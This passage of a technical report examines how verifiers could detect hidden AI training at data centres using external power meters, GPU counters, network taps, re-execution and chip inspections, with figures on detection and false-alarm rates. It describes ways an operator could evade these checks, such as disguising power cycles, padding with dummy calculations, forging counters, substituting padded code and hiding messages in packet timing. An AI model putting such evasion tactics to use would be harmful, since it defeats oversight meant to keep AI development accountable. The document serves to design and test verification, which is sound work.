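A verifier would watch for much longer than five minutes. A day contains 288 such windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at every honest site. Instead of reacting to single windows, Kimpson and colleagues combine them. They compare each window's score with 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run, and calculate p, roughly the share of those windows that scored at least as high. Then they convert p into a factor:

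e = 1 / (2√p)

The method multiplies the factors from successive windows and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. An average window (p = 0.5) multiplies the product by 0.71, while a window in the top 1% multiplies it by at least 5. At an honest site the factor averages 1 or less, which keeps the chance of reaching 1,000 below one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. This assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the method raised three false alarms.

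Against the strongest disguise, the method caught 44% of 200 simulated runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would add little, because 25 of the 26 runs that escaped for a day produced scores too close to an honest site's for the product of the scores to grow.

The disguise doesn't slow the chips down, but training needs more computation to reach the same result. In small tests, it needed 93% more with the form of disguise that was hardest to detect, and 267% more with another form, which the method always caught within six hours. At 93%, a hidden run like the 4,000-GPU example, which would normally take 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, would need about 5.2 × 10²⁴.

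These figures come from a model with 30 million parameters that Kimpson and colleagues trained on one A100. When the training settings were tuned separately for the disguised and the honest run, the 93% fell to 81%, and nobody knows what the figure would be for a frontier model. Scher and Thiergart had expected operators to be able to disguise large power swings with only a small loss of performance. The simulation suggests that the loss is larger than they expected for the disguises tested so far, but only eight have been tested, and a determined state would presumably try more.

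### Honest loads that trigger an alarm

Kimpson and colleagues simulated several loads that had a regular rhythm but were not training, to see which would trigger an alarm. These included a non-AI program with a similar cycle, inference requests that arrived at regular intervals, and an oscillating power controller. Three classification rules used more information than the tracker did, but they still labelled at least 97% of the recordings of these loads as training.

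Some honest AI work might have the same problem. Servers that only process prompts, or that test a model on a large set of questions, may repeat similar steps in a regular cycle. The hardware may also cause regular fluctuations in power. The power-management loop of an A100 produced one at 0.31–0.45 Hz, inside the range the tracker searches. In a large cluster, many such loops would run out of step, so their fluctuations would partly cancel and should matter less than on one card.

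Power equipment can also oscillate on its own. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted* (2026) reports that the grid operator Dominion observed an oscillation of 14.7–14.8 Hz that lasted about two hours in an area with many data centres. The owner of one facility confirmed that its backup power units had caused it. The frequency is far above the tracker's range, but the incident shows that a persistent oscillation doesn't have to come from computing.

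Gravitational-wave researchers list the frequencies that their own instruments produce and discard any signal that matches. A verifier could compile such a list for each site, although Kimpson and colleagues warn that it would create blind spots. To compile the list, the verifier would need access to the hardware and a period in which it could be sure that no large training run was under way. The reference recordings for the signature check raise the same difficulty.

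### Measurements from working systems

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) gives the best public evidence that the cycle exists at scale. The paper, by researchers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports power readings from a large training job on racks of H100s. Power rose close to the GPUs' rated maximum during computation and could fall close to idle during communication. Power fell by only 30% in the simulation, so in this respect the simulation makes detection harder than it would be in practice.

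The frequency is less reassuring, because the tracker doesn't search below 0.3 Hz and power can fluctuate more slowly than that during training. Choukse and colleagues found most of the fluctuation between 0.2 and 3 Hz, which overlaps with the tracker's range, but they also say that the time between drops can be anything from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Jensen and colleagues analysed what appears to be the same recording and found its largest dips about 22 seconds apart, or 0.045 Hz. Llama 3.1 405B took about 6.2 seconds per training step, so its basic cycle would be 0.16 Hz, which is also below the tracker's range.

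A slow cycle that isn't a smooth wave also produces weaker lines at multiples of its frequency, some of them inside the tracker's range. For dips 22 seconds apart, these lines would be 0.045 Hz apart, closer than the tracker's steps of 0.0625 Hz, so the tracker would probably register a general rise instead of a line. The verifier could search lower frequencies, but would need longer frames, since the 16-second frames are shorter than one 22-second cycle. The meter could then be slower, because one-second averaging hardly affects a cycle that long. Until someone tests this on real recordings, the 96% applies only to training with a cycle of about a second.

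Measurements on smaller systems confirm that the power swings of individual machines add up. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* covers fine-tuning of Llama-2 70B and training of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on up to 16 machines with four H100s each. In both cases the fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of machines, as expected if the machines work in step. Had they worked independently, the fluctuations on 16 machines would have been only four times those on one. On 16 machines, the Stable Diffusion job drew between about 12 and 48 kilowatts.

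But these recordings can't confirm the one-second cycle. Much of the variation came from slower changes, such as pauses to test the model. The researchers also read the GPUs' power through NVML every tenth of a second, but the H100's default reading is an average over a second. They then used the measurements to simulate whole data centres in one-minute steps, which are far too long to show the cycle.

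The inference measurements suggest that ordinary inference could cause false alarms. When a server answered a constant stream of requests for three minutes, its power was fairly level but sometimes dropped suddenly, and Kimpson and colleagues' model of inference doesn't include such drops. Irregular drops shouldn't produce a line, but nobody has tested the tracker on real chatbot traffic.

Researchers were identifying programs from shared power meters before the current generation of AI. Copos and Peisert experimented between 2015 and 2017 on a supercomputer rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, partly because people had misused such machines to mine cryptocurrency. One sensor measured the combined power use of all 36 computers in the rack. Copos and Peisert recorded power use during 50 runs of each of 12 scientific test programs, then trained a random forest to recognise the programs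 from these recordings.

With one program running at a time, they could identify most programs with precision and recall as high as 90%. Precision is the share of identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of runs that the method finds. They could also identify programs while others were running on the rack, though results ranged from modest to 97% precision and 95% recall. So measuring many computers together doesn't necessarily make the jobs unrecognisable.

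However, the rack contained ordinary processors and no GPUs, the programs always had the same input, and nobody tried to evade detection. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) later released labelled recordings for similar research, but they come from the cluster's own monitoring logs, which an outside verifier couldn't accept without checking.

### Would smoothing and batteries erase the signal?

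The power swings that a verifier wants to measure can damage generators and, if they match a natural frequency of the grid, spread over long distances. Electricity companies may therefore limit fluctuations in a certain frequency range, and Choukse and colleagues give 0.1–20 Hz as an example. That range includes every swing the tracker is meant to detect. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) simulates batteries and capacitors tuned to suppress swings around 0.5 Hz in particular. An operator could buy such equipment for ordinary reasons, and it would still weaken the verifier's signal.

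How much it weakens the signal depends on where the smoothing happens:

| Place | Reported effect | Where a meter could still find the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the GPUs | Removed the pulses from a large Meta training cluster | Perhaps nowhere |
| Smoothing built into the GPU | Leaves a swing of at least 20% of the GPU's rated power | Anywhere, but weaker |
| Battery in the rack | Spread sudden changes over 30 seconds or more in a prototype | Between the battery and the GPUs |
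| Battery for the whole site | Offset 40–60% of fluctuations in one study; cut variability by 70% at one site | Inside the building, or at the battery |

Software that smooths power draw is the most serious problem for metering. Ardestani and colleagues fill the pauses in training with dummy calculations that draw up to 800 watts per GPU. They report that this completely removed the training-related pulses and slowed training by less than 3%. If the power never drops, no meter can detect the pause, wherever it is installed. The result is also evidence that such pulses occur across a whole cluster when nobody smooths them.

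The GB200 has a built-in alternative that keeps the GPU's power above a chosen floor. The floor cannot exceed 90% of the rated power and short peaks can reach 110%, so some of the cycle remains. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a 90% floor increased energy use by 10.5%. This extra energy does no useful work but makes an energy total harder to account for, and an honest operator would have to declare it.

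Batteries don't waste energy in this way, but they cost more. Jensen and colleagues' system puts one in each rack, and a prototype rated at 10 kilowatts turned sudden drops into gradual changes. Batteries for a whole site smooth power less thoroughly. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites the two site results in the table. Partial smoothing may not affect the tracker much. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated power equipment that removed half of the signal near the training frequency, the detection rate fell by no more than two percentage points. Removing 90–100% of the signal roughly halved the detection rate in the worst cases. They did not report a result for a 70% reduction.

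If the operator installs a battery, the verifier can put a second meter between the battery and the GPUs. The verifier can also meter the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training cycle to cancel the cycle's power swings. Both are practical for a site battery. For batteries inside racks, the verifier would need a meter in each rack. Meta's site has about 2,300 GPU racks, estimated from the number of GPUs per rack, and 60 main switchboards.

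No extra meter would help against dummy calculations, but the smooth power draw they produce can itself be suspicious. Inference requests don't make power draw rise and fall together across a whole data centre, so an operator that only serves a chatbot has little reason to smooth a one-second cycle. The verifier could ask operators to declare any smoothing and explain why they need it. A flat, high power draw through the night would also be unusual for a chatbot. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* simulated an inference centre where demand rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m., though this pattern faded when the servers were busy most of the time. These signs would only justify a closer look, because a site could also be busy at night serving users in other countries.

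A separate trend is for data centres to adjust their power demand to suit the grid. *NVIDIA And Google Want AI Data Centers To Give Power Back* (Lilly, 2026) reports that NVIDIA, Google and the start-up Emerald AI formed an alliance in September 2026 to promote data centres that reduce their demand when the grid is under stress. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes an AI data centre in the UK that lowered its power use at peak times while protecting its most important jobs.

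Such adjustments are likely to last minutes or hours, so they wouldn't hide a one-second cycle. They could confuse a verifier who compares energy use with declared work, because jobs pause or move for reasons unrelated to the declaration. The grid operator's record of its requests would help explain the pauses. The batteries and generators that come with flexibility are a bigger complication, because they can power the chips without any electricity passing through the grid meter. Some sites will also send power back to the grid.

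### Accuracy, seals and several supplies

Measuring total energy requires accuracy and complete coverage, but the meter can be slow. Detecting a training cycle requires a fast meter, though a reading that is 5% too high throughout doesn't affect the result, because the tracker only compares each frequency with the median of the same frame. A verifier who wants both measurements may find it simplest to install one instrument of each type.

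International standards sort electricity meters into accuracy classes. A class 0.2S meter, which is common for very large customers, should be accurate to within 0.2% over most of its range. For Meta's 150-megawatt site, 0.2% is 300 kilowatts, about as much as 170 of the site's 83,000 GPUs use, including their share of networking and cooling. At high voltage, the meter also depends on instrument transformers, which reduce the current and voltage to levels the meter can handle but add some error. Even so, the total error should be well below the 5% that Kimpson and colleagues allowed for the A100's built-in energy counter.

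Calibration still matters because meters can be consistently wrong. Ardestani and colleagues compared readings from the power supplies in Meta's racks with those from an oscilloscope and from sensors on the panels that feed several racks. They found that the power supplies consistently reported more power than the racks were drawing, and that they could correct most of the error by using the 70th percentile of each minute's readings instead of the maximum. A verifier could check its meters by connecting a portable reference meter on each visit and by comparing meters at different levels of the building's power distribution. The readings of all the panels, plus cable losses, should add up to the reading at the switchboard that feeds them.

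Cooling needs its own meters. Meta planned for it to take about 300 kilowatts of the 3 megawatts at each main switchboard, but demand rose in summer and sometimes exceeded the plan. A verifier who subtracted a fixed amount for cooling would overestimate the computing in hot weather and underestimate it in cold weather. Because cooling demand changes slowly, it should hardly affect the tracker.

The seals have to cover the transformers, the wiring between them and the meter, and the data connection, as well as the meter's case. Otherwise, an operator could leave the meter untouched and change a transformer's wiring so that the meter receives only part of the signal. The meter should also sign its readings with its own key, for the same reasons that a chip should. Where an electricity company has a separate billing meter, the verifier can compare the two totals. This comparison is useful against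 a private operator, but less so under a treaty, where the state being monitored may control the electricity company.

Large sites rarely have a single supply. Meta's has five buildings with 12 main switchboards each, and a site may have more than one connection to the grid. The verifier can total the energy by metering every supply, but it also needs accurate clocks to look for a training cycle in the combined power. If two supplies each carry half of a run with a 1 Hz cycle and their meters' clocks differ by half a second, the highs of one line up with the lows of the other and the cycle disappears from the sum. An error of a twentieth of a second would shrink the cycle by only about 1%. The verifier can avoid the problem by running the tracker on each meter separately. If the same cycle drifts in the same way on several meters, one job is probably using all of those supplies.

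With generators and batteries on site, the grid meter no longer shows how much electricity the site uses. The verifier has to calculate it:

energy used = imports − exports + generation + battery discharge − battery charging

If a site imports 100 megawatts, generates 40 and exports 10, it uses 130. A verifier with only the import reading would miss 30 megawatts. Backup generators need meters too, even if the operator says they run only for monthly tests. A missing meter on any of these sources would make the energy total too low and could leave the verifier unaware of a whole group of chips.

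## Cross-checking declarations, power and counters

Once meters cover every electricity supply to a site, the verifier can compare the energy the site used with the energy its declared jobs should have used, and compare both with the chips' counters. The procedure below applies only to chips on the verifier's register ("enrolled hardware"). There is no agreed standard for this procedure, which combines the compute accounting that Baker and colleagues proposed with checks that later researchers tested one at a time.

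In this example, the operator now declares that the 4,000 H100s from the earlier training job, in 500 servers of eight, spent 20 days serving a chatbot. The power figures are invented.

### The comparison, step by step

The verifier starts with chip-hours, because it can count them without assuming anything about efficiency. Over 20 days, 4,000 chips provide 1.92 million chip-hours. Suppose the operator declares 1.8 million chip-hours of serving users and 120,000 of idle time and repairs. The total matches, so the verifier next looks for serial numbers that are not on the register, hours that no job covers, and chips that two jobs claim at the same time.

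Some declared jobs may not be AI work. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such jobs to other kinds of chip or giving each type of job its own test. Cryptocurrency mining is easy to confirm because anyone can check the result quickly, and a verifier can re-run part of a physics simulation from a saved state. Implausible declarations would also raise suspicion, such as an AI company claiming to have spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations.

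Next, the verifier predicts the readings. The model's size, the number of tokens and the number format give the operations, and dividing these by the peak rate and the running time gives the expected tensor activity. For power, Baker and colleagues use the relation

operations = ∫ P(t) · η(M(t)) dt

where P is the power and η is the number of operations per joule. M stands for whatever the verifier knows about the state of the hardware, such as its temperature, cooling and wear. Working backwards from the declared operations gives the expected energy. Because η is uncertain, the prediction has to be a range. Suppose that similar jobs in the past drew 4.5 to 5.5 kilowatts per server, with tensor activity of 8–12%.

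The counters show tensor activity of 10%, as predicted, but the verifier's meters show 7 kilowatts per server. That is 1.5 kilowatts above the top of the range, and the excess adds up to 360 megawatt-hours for the whole cluster over 20 days. If undeclared work used 1.5 pJ per operation, that energy would be enough for about 9 × 10²³ operations, a third as many as in the earlier training job.

To check the prediction, the verifier re-runs a random sample of the declared requests on the same type of server. If the re-run also draws 7 kilowatts, the prediction was too low, for instance because small batches forced the chips to fetch the weights more often, and the declared requests account for the excess. If it draws 5 kilowatts, the excess needs another explanation.

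Re-runs require the users' original prompts, but some AI companies promise certain customers that they won't keep them. Baker and colleagues suggest storing prompts for only a few days, letting large customers keep their own logs, and exempting small customers. They estimate that storage would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of inference. The exemption would make the accounts less exact, because a small customer might not notice if the company ran a smaller model than it declared.

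### What a mismatch can mean

In the table, "utilisation" means tensor activity, not the basic GPU utilisation counter.

| Declared load | External power | Reported utilisation | Innocent explanations | Suspicious explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Low | Fans or other equipment on the same meter; work outside the tensor cores | Undeclared work with forged counters |
| Low | High | High | Late declaration; recomputation; dummy calculations that smooth the power draw | Undeclared work with genuine counters |
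| High | Low | High | Efficient number format; a supply without a meter | Invented job with forged counters; chips moved to another site |
| High | Low | Low | Job crashed or waited for data; operator declared its plan instead of the outcome | Invented job, meant to explain energy that hidden work used on other days |
| Any | As predicted | Readings missing | Maintenance; driver reload; network fault | Operator stopped the monitoring agent during a hidden job |
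| Inference | As predicted in total, but with a regular cycle | As predicted | Honest work in regular batches; a power-control loop | Training declared as inference |

The example belongs in the top row and deserves close attention because the verifier's own instrument contradicts two records that the operator controls. The verifier can narrow the cause by comparing the meter reading with the power that the GPUs report. If the eight GPUs report 3.5 kilowatts and the meter shows 7, either the rest of the server is using the other 3.5 kilowatts or the GPU figures are false. A separate meter on the fans and ordinary processors would show which.

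An inspector can easily test the explanation in the third row, that the chips were moved, by checking in person. Testing most of the other explanations requires records that only the operator has.

### Investigating what remains

An unexplained difference doesn't prove a violation. Baker and colleagues describe increasingly forceful responses, beginning with a request for clarification. Arms-control agreements often have a permanent commission of experts for this purpose, so that small technical problems don't turn into political disputes.

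If the answer doesn't resolve the discrepancy, the verifier can investigate the suspicious servers more closely, for example by re-running many more of their jobs. Doing this routinely for every server would take too many resources. Closer investigation is also inconvenient for the operator, which gives it a reason to keep accurate records.

The operator could then disclose more. A confidential test might normally return only "pass" or "fail", but the two sides could agree to let it return a few kilobytes of detail. That is far too little to contain a large model's weights, but it could reveal an algorithm. The two sides could also let more people examine the declaration directly, starting with the operator's relevant employees. If necessary, the verifier's staff could eventually read the code.

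In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off the cluster during the investigation. At two dollars per GPU-hour, switching off 4,000 chips would cost about $190,000 a day. Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for ambiguous findings. Without such penalties, an operator might commit many small violations, each too unclear to punish.

### How independent the records are

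Two suspicious records are worth much more than one only if they don't have the same cause. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 1% chance that an operator is cheating, which is odds of 1 to 99. The meter then gives a reading that is 20 times as likely with a cheating operator as with an honest one. The counters give one that is 10 times as likely. If the two are independent, the verifier multiplies the odds by both ratios:

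(1 × 20 × 10) / 99 = 200/99, or a probability of about 67%.

If the counter reading merely repeats the meter reading, it adds nothing:

(1 × 20) / 99 = 20/99, or about 17%.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose half of the honest operators who trigger the meter alarm also trigger the counter alarm, while cheating operators always trigger both. After a meter alarm, a counter alarm is only twice as likely with a cheating operator as with an honest one. The odds of cheating become 40 to 99, a probability of about 29%. A verifier can measure this overlap by running both checks on work it knows to be honest.

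Data from honest operators can't show how the records behave when an operator forges them. The declaration, the counters and the GPU-reported power can all pass through the operator's software, so one program could forge all three consistently. Agreement among them is therefore weak evidence of honesty. If honest operators produce matching records 95% of the time and cheating ones 90% of the time, a match lowers a 1% probability of cheating only to 0.95%. If cheating operators could match an external meter only 30% of the time, a match would lower that probability to about 0.3%.

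Even an external meter isn't fully independent, because the operator decides what the chips do. An operator could declare code padded with useless calculations, skip them in the original run, and use the time saved to train a model. When the verifier re-ran the declared code, the output, running time, energy and average tensor activity could all match the original run. To discover the substitution, the verifier would have to find the useless code or notice that the readings changed over time in a different way.

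Causes other than cheating can also affect several records at once. On a hot day, chips may slow down, which changes their power draw, their counter readings and the time a job takes. A software update can do the same. A clock that is an hour off can make every job on a server look wrong.

Three of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification seek independent evidence from people rather than hardware: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Any large hidden project would need accomplices. OpenAI, for example, named 287 contributors to GPT-4. But a determined state might restrict the project to a small, loyal group.

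### Network traffic as a further signal

Network taps would produce a record that the operator's software can't simply rewrite. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on the links between a data centre and the outside world that would hash all traffic in both directions, as in the MIRI design.

The new part is meant to stop an operator from smuggling data past the taps. The operator could hide a message in technical fields that accompany the data, such as port numbers, or in the exact timing of packets. The device would overwrite these fields with random values and retime the packets. If one side chose the random values, it could use them to send messages, so each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two.

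A passive optical splitter would let the operator check that the device sent the verifier nothing but hashes, so no single processor would need to be trusted by both sides. The device doesn't exist yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost roughly the salaries of a small engineering team for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts.

Such a device at the edge of a data centre makes it harder to extract the results of hidden training, but it can't detect the training directly. It also can't remove messages hidden in the text users send in, and someone would have to guard the building against other ways of moving data.

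A traffic record could also supply a token count, which power readings and counters don't provide. A model with 50 billion parameters performs about 10¹¹ operations per token, so 4,000 H100s at an MFU of 10% should process about 4 million tokens per second. If the recorded prompts and answers account for only 1 million, three-quarters of the computing would be unaccounted for. There might be an innocent explanation, since some models generate long chains of reasoning that users never receive. The operator would have to declare those tokens separately, and the verifier could confirm a sample by re-execution.

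Taps inside the cluster would give more direct evidence of the training, but they would produce too much data to store in full. Baker and colleagues put the links between servers at around 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Links between individual chips are faster still, and tapping them would probably require new hardware. The taps would therefore have to store random samples or process the data immediately. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such data that a cluster ran only the declared program.

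### False alarms across a fleet

Each additional check brings its own false alarms. Kimpson's signature check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU. At the same rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 an hour, or 27,000 a day. If each took ten minutes to review, about 190 people would have to be on duty at all times.

This figure comes from a short test, mostly of an idle GPU, and could be far too high or too low. The upper limit for declared decoding is 6.3 alarms per GPU per hour, which would mean 63,000 alarms an hour across 10,000 busy GPUs.

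Suppose the verifier can investigate ten alarms a day. Together, 10,000 GPUs run for 240,000 GPU-hours a day, so the monitor could raise at most one alarm per 24,000 GPU-hours, a rate about 2,700 times lower than in Kimpson's test. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor meets this limit, the verifier would need about 72,000 GPU-hours of honest work with no alarms. This would take eight years with one probe or a month with a hundred.

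Raising the alarm threshold wouldn't achieve such a reduction, because some hidden training scored only just above Kimpson's threshold.

A better option is to measure how long each chip stays in alarm. On undeclared non-AI work, Kimpson's monitor raised only four alarms in 57 minutes, but it was in alarm 99.8% of the time. During idle time, it was in alarm at most about 0.1% of the time. A verifier enforcing a monthly limit could ignore alarms lasting a few seconds and investigate chips that spend an hour a day in alarm.

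An operator might respond by spreading short bursts of training across many chips, so the verifier should also pool readings from all of them. If each of 10,000 GPUs shows a false alarm 0.1% of the time, about ten will show one at any moment. If the errors are independent, the number would almost never exceed 30, so 30 could be the threshold for an investigation. Hidden training on 20 chips might then go unnoticed. Twenty H100s at an MFU of 40% would perform about 2 × 10²² operations in a month, or 0.2% of the European threshold for systemic risk.

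Pooling results across chips works less well when the chips tend to show errors at the same time. Kimpson's idle-time results varied so much from day to day that an honest operator's whole fleet might exceed the limit on some days.

The same problem limits the benefit of waiting for two signals to agree. The 10,000 GPUs fill 1,250 servers, which run 30,000 server-hours a day. If the power check and the counter check each flag 1% of honest server-hours, each produces 300 false alarms a day. With independent errors, only three would coincide. But if half of the power check's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the counter check, about 150 would coincide. Requiring both signals also means missing more cheating. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of cases would both raise an alarm in only 81%.

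Random sampling reduces the workload more predictably. If the verifier analyses 100 randomly chosen GPUs each day, Kimpson's rate would produce about 11 alarms an hour. A hidden run on 200 of the 10,000 chips would have about a 13% chance of avoiding the sample on any one day. With a new sample every day for a week, its chance of avoiding all of them would be less than one in a million. The operator mustn't know the sample in advance, so every GPU would still need a sensor, and the verifier would choose which recordings to analyse after they were made.

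### The comparison with nuclear material accountancy

Nuclear inspectors also have to deal with unexplained differences. In a plant that processes plutonium, they calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF) over a period:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Every quantity has a measurement error, so the MUF is rarely exactly zero even in an honest plant. Inspectors have to judge whether it is larger than measurement errors can explain. In compute accounting, the corresponding quantity is

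unexplained operations = estimated operations − operations in confirmed jobs

In both kinds of accounting, the verifier has to separate random errors from systematic ones. Suppose the verifier's prediction for each of the 500 servers is off by 350 watts. If the errors are random, they largely cancel, and the total is off by about 8 kilowatts. If they all go in the same direction because the verifier assumed the wrong energy per operation, the total is off by 175 kilowatts. Adding more servers or waiting another month won't remove that error.

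In both systems, an anomaly first leads to an inquiry. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) commonly responds to certain ambiguous findings by having a facility's entire stock remeasured, despite the time and cost.

The comparison with plutonium accounting fails most clearly for past computation. Plutonium that was in the plant last month should still be there or have a record of where it went. A verifier can recount the chips but not the operations they performed last month, so it can only examine the records and re-run a sample of the declared work.

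Measurement is also harder. Nuclear inspectors compare kilograms with kilograms, while a compute verifier has to convert joules into operations at an uncertain rate.

The amount of computing that matters also isn't fixed. The IAEA uses eight kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb, and the physics behind that number doesn't change. But AI developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing, so an unexplained remainder that is harmless today might be enough for a dangerous model a few years later. Baker and colleagues therefore think that methods with a large margin of error will probably work best in the early years of an agreement.

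Cankaya and colleagues point out that computing power has many more civilian uses than fissile material. An AI cluster may run thousands of different jobs a day, and each new kind of job can cause an innocent anomaly. But like nuclear facilities, chips are specialised and take up a lot of space, so Baker and colleagues consider computing easier to account for than data, algorithms or researchers.

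### What to deploy first

*Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for starting with the counters that GPUs already provide. Publicly funded clusters would publish these counter readings with labels describing each job. The post suggests starting with Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 GPUs, where researchers train the open model Apertus. Other clusters could join later, and the project could add power meters, network taps and other instruments.

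The model for this is Galmon, a volunteer network that monitors Europe's Galileo navigation satellites. Volunteers built it within about two months of a week-long Galileo outage in 2019, without a treaty or official permission. Unlike satellite signals, which anyone can receive, chip counters are public only if the operator chooses to publish them. According to the post, operators can forge these readings, and those who volunteer would mostly be the ones nobody worries about. A company might even cite its participation as a reason to avoid real verification.

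These are serious objections to using the project for enforcement, but the data would still be valuable. Researchers need long recordings of honest work to measure false alarms, and a cluster the size of Alps produces 72,000 GPU-hours in about seven hours. The recordings would also show how often different counters go wrong together, but not how well a check works against an operator trying to evade it.

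Cankaya would start with network taps and re-execution, in a system that doesn't require both sides to trust any digital component. He thinks the work should probably begin with inference. Inspectors would audit finished models until someone can verify training.

Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also relies on taps and re-execution. Among other things, it would let data centres run approved models while preventing them from training new ones. The operator would remove the fast network used to connect racks of chips for training, limit traffic on the remaining network and regularly wipe the racks' memory. The verifier would re-run a sample of the recorded traffic. These measures don't require power readings or utilisation counters.

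The debate over Plan A is mainly about whether these restrictions would hold. One suggested limit is 10 megabytes per second for each rack. At that rate, sending one update for a trillion-parameter model would take 28 hours, at one byte per parameter. But some training methods compress updates heavily and exchange them only once every few dozen steps. With the compression used to train the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B, the same update would take about 45 minutes. It isn't clear whether such methods would work for a frontier model on thousands of racks.

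Memory wipes also have practical problems. In a first test by Amodo Design, wiping a rack took about a day and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Moving the storage drives out of the racks might solve much of this.

Re-execution can confirm which program ran, but not whether that program was training a model. Plan A addresses this with a list of approved programs and weights. The computer that performs the re-runs might also leak secrets if only the verifier trusts it. If its outgoing data were limited to one kilobit per second, stealing a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years, but a description of a valuable algorithm could still leak in minutes.

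Which measures to start with depends on the operator. A domestic regulator could learn a lot from existing counters because it can punish a company for forging records. Between rival states, counters alone would be of little use, and the case for taps and re-execution is much stronger. External power meters would be useful in either situation because the verifier can own them and they respond to hidden work inside the cluster, even if its results never cross a monitored link.

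### Whether anyone has tested the whole procedure

There appears to be no published end-to-end trial in which an operator declares its jobs, a verifier compares them with external meters and counters, and a separate team tries to cheat. Kimpson's experiment did part of this by comparing current readings with declared work, but it included no counters or re-execution, and Kimpson ran both the declared work and the hidden training himself.

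Researchers are still deciding what to build. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people drew up plans for verifying future AI treaties. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a May 2026 meeting where over 100 researchers and engineers discussed re-execution, external sensors and other methods. Baker and colleagues list pilot programmes and adversarial testing among the work still to be done.

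A first trial could use 300 GPUs rather than a frontier data centre. In a month of ordinary work, they would provide 216,000 GPU-hours, three times the amount needed to establish the alarm rate calculated above. An independent team could hide training on some days without telling the verifier which ones, and the verifier would have to submit its findings before learning the answers. Researchers could then measure how often the combined checks miss hidden work and how often the three records fail together.

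## Chips that are not enrolled

The checks described so far cover only enrolled chips. On the cluster of 4,000 H100s, the declared jobs could account for all the chip-hours, and the meters and counters could match them, but the verifier still couldn't tell whether there was another chip in a different building. No job declaration would list that chip, its electricity wouldn't pass through the verifier's meters, and no monitoring agent would read its counters.

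Unenrolled chips are also more useful for hidden work than enrolled ones. On enrolled hardware, hidden work has to fit within the hidden-compute bound β, while an unenrolled chip can spend all its time on it:

computation not excluded = β × enrolled capacity + unenrolled capacity

If the single-GPU bound of 0.059 held for a whole cluster, 10,000 enrolled A100s could hide as much computation as 590 A100s running at their peak rate. An operator with 590 unenrolled A100s could double that amount, and better meters on the enrolled chips would not detect the extra computation.

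A verifier might find unenrolled chips in a building it already meters, because they add to the building's electricity total. It has no such total for a building it doesn't know about, so it would need another way to find chips there.

### Extra chips at a declared site

For a declared site, the verifier can draw up a power balance:

unexplained power = site power − PUE × power of registered equipment

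NVIDIA's own eight-GPU H100 server has a rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per GPU, including CPUs, fans and network parts. If the 4,000 H100s are in servers that draw this much, the registered equipment draws 5.1 megawatts, and at a PUE of 1.2 the whole site should draw 6.12 megawatts.

The weak point is the PUE, which changes with the weather and the load. If the verifier knows it only to within ±0.05, the expected total is uncertain by 0.05 × 5.1 = 0.255 megawatts in each direction. Each additional GPU, with its share of cooling, adds 1.53 kilowatts, so that margin could cover about 167 more GPUs. In the worst case, the true PUE is 1.15 and the verifier objects only when the reading exceeds what a PUE of 1.25 would explain. The operator could then run nearly 350 extra GPUs without an objection.

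At an MFU of 40%, 167 H100s would take almost five years to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the gap at a site this size is tolerable under a rule like the European one. But the gap grows in proportion to the site. At a site with 100,000 registered H100s and the same percentage uncertainty, about 4,200 unregistered ones could go undetected, and they could reach the threshold in ten weeks.

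The balance also requires measuring the power the registered equipment draws, because its rated power is a poor substitute. If the 500 servers were answering chatbot users at 7 kilowatts each, a site with no unregistered GPUs would draw only 4.2 megawatts. A verifier that expected 6.12 megawatts could miss about 1,250 unregistered GPUs.

Metering each rack removes the PUE from the calculation. The verifier adds up the rack readings and compares them with the reading at the switchboard that supplies the computer halls. If meter errors and cable losses together leave half a per cent uncertain, about 25 kilowatts are unexplained, enough to power 20 GPUs. Someone also has to check that the separately metered cooling circuits supply only cooling equipment, because the operator could otherwise run a row of servers from the pumps' supply.

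A rack meter can't show how many GPUs the rack contains. If an operator added an unregistered server to a registered rack, the verifier would see only that the rack drew more power than expected, which small batches or an inefficient program could also cause. Counting the chips on site can settle this. Scher and Thiergart consider inspections the one method that could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit the site, count the chips and install security cameras. The cameras are mainly meant to make sure that declared chips don't leave, but they would also record new ones arriving.

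At a large site, inspectors could open a random sample of racks. If the 167 extra GPUs are in 21 servers, each in a different rack, checking 20 of the 125 racks would find at least one of those servers about 98% of the time. Sampling wouldn't help if the operator had put all the extra servers in a locked room left off the floor plan. The power balance is the better test in that case, although, unlike a physical count, it can't detect servers that are switched off.

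### Signs of an undeclared site

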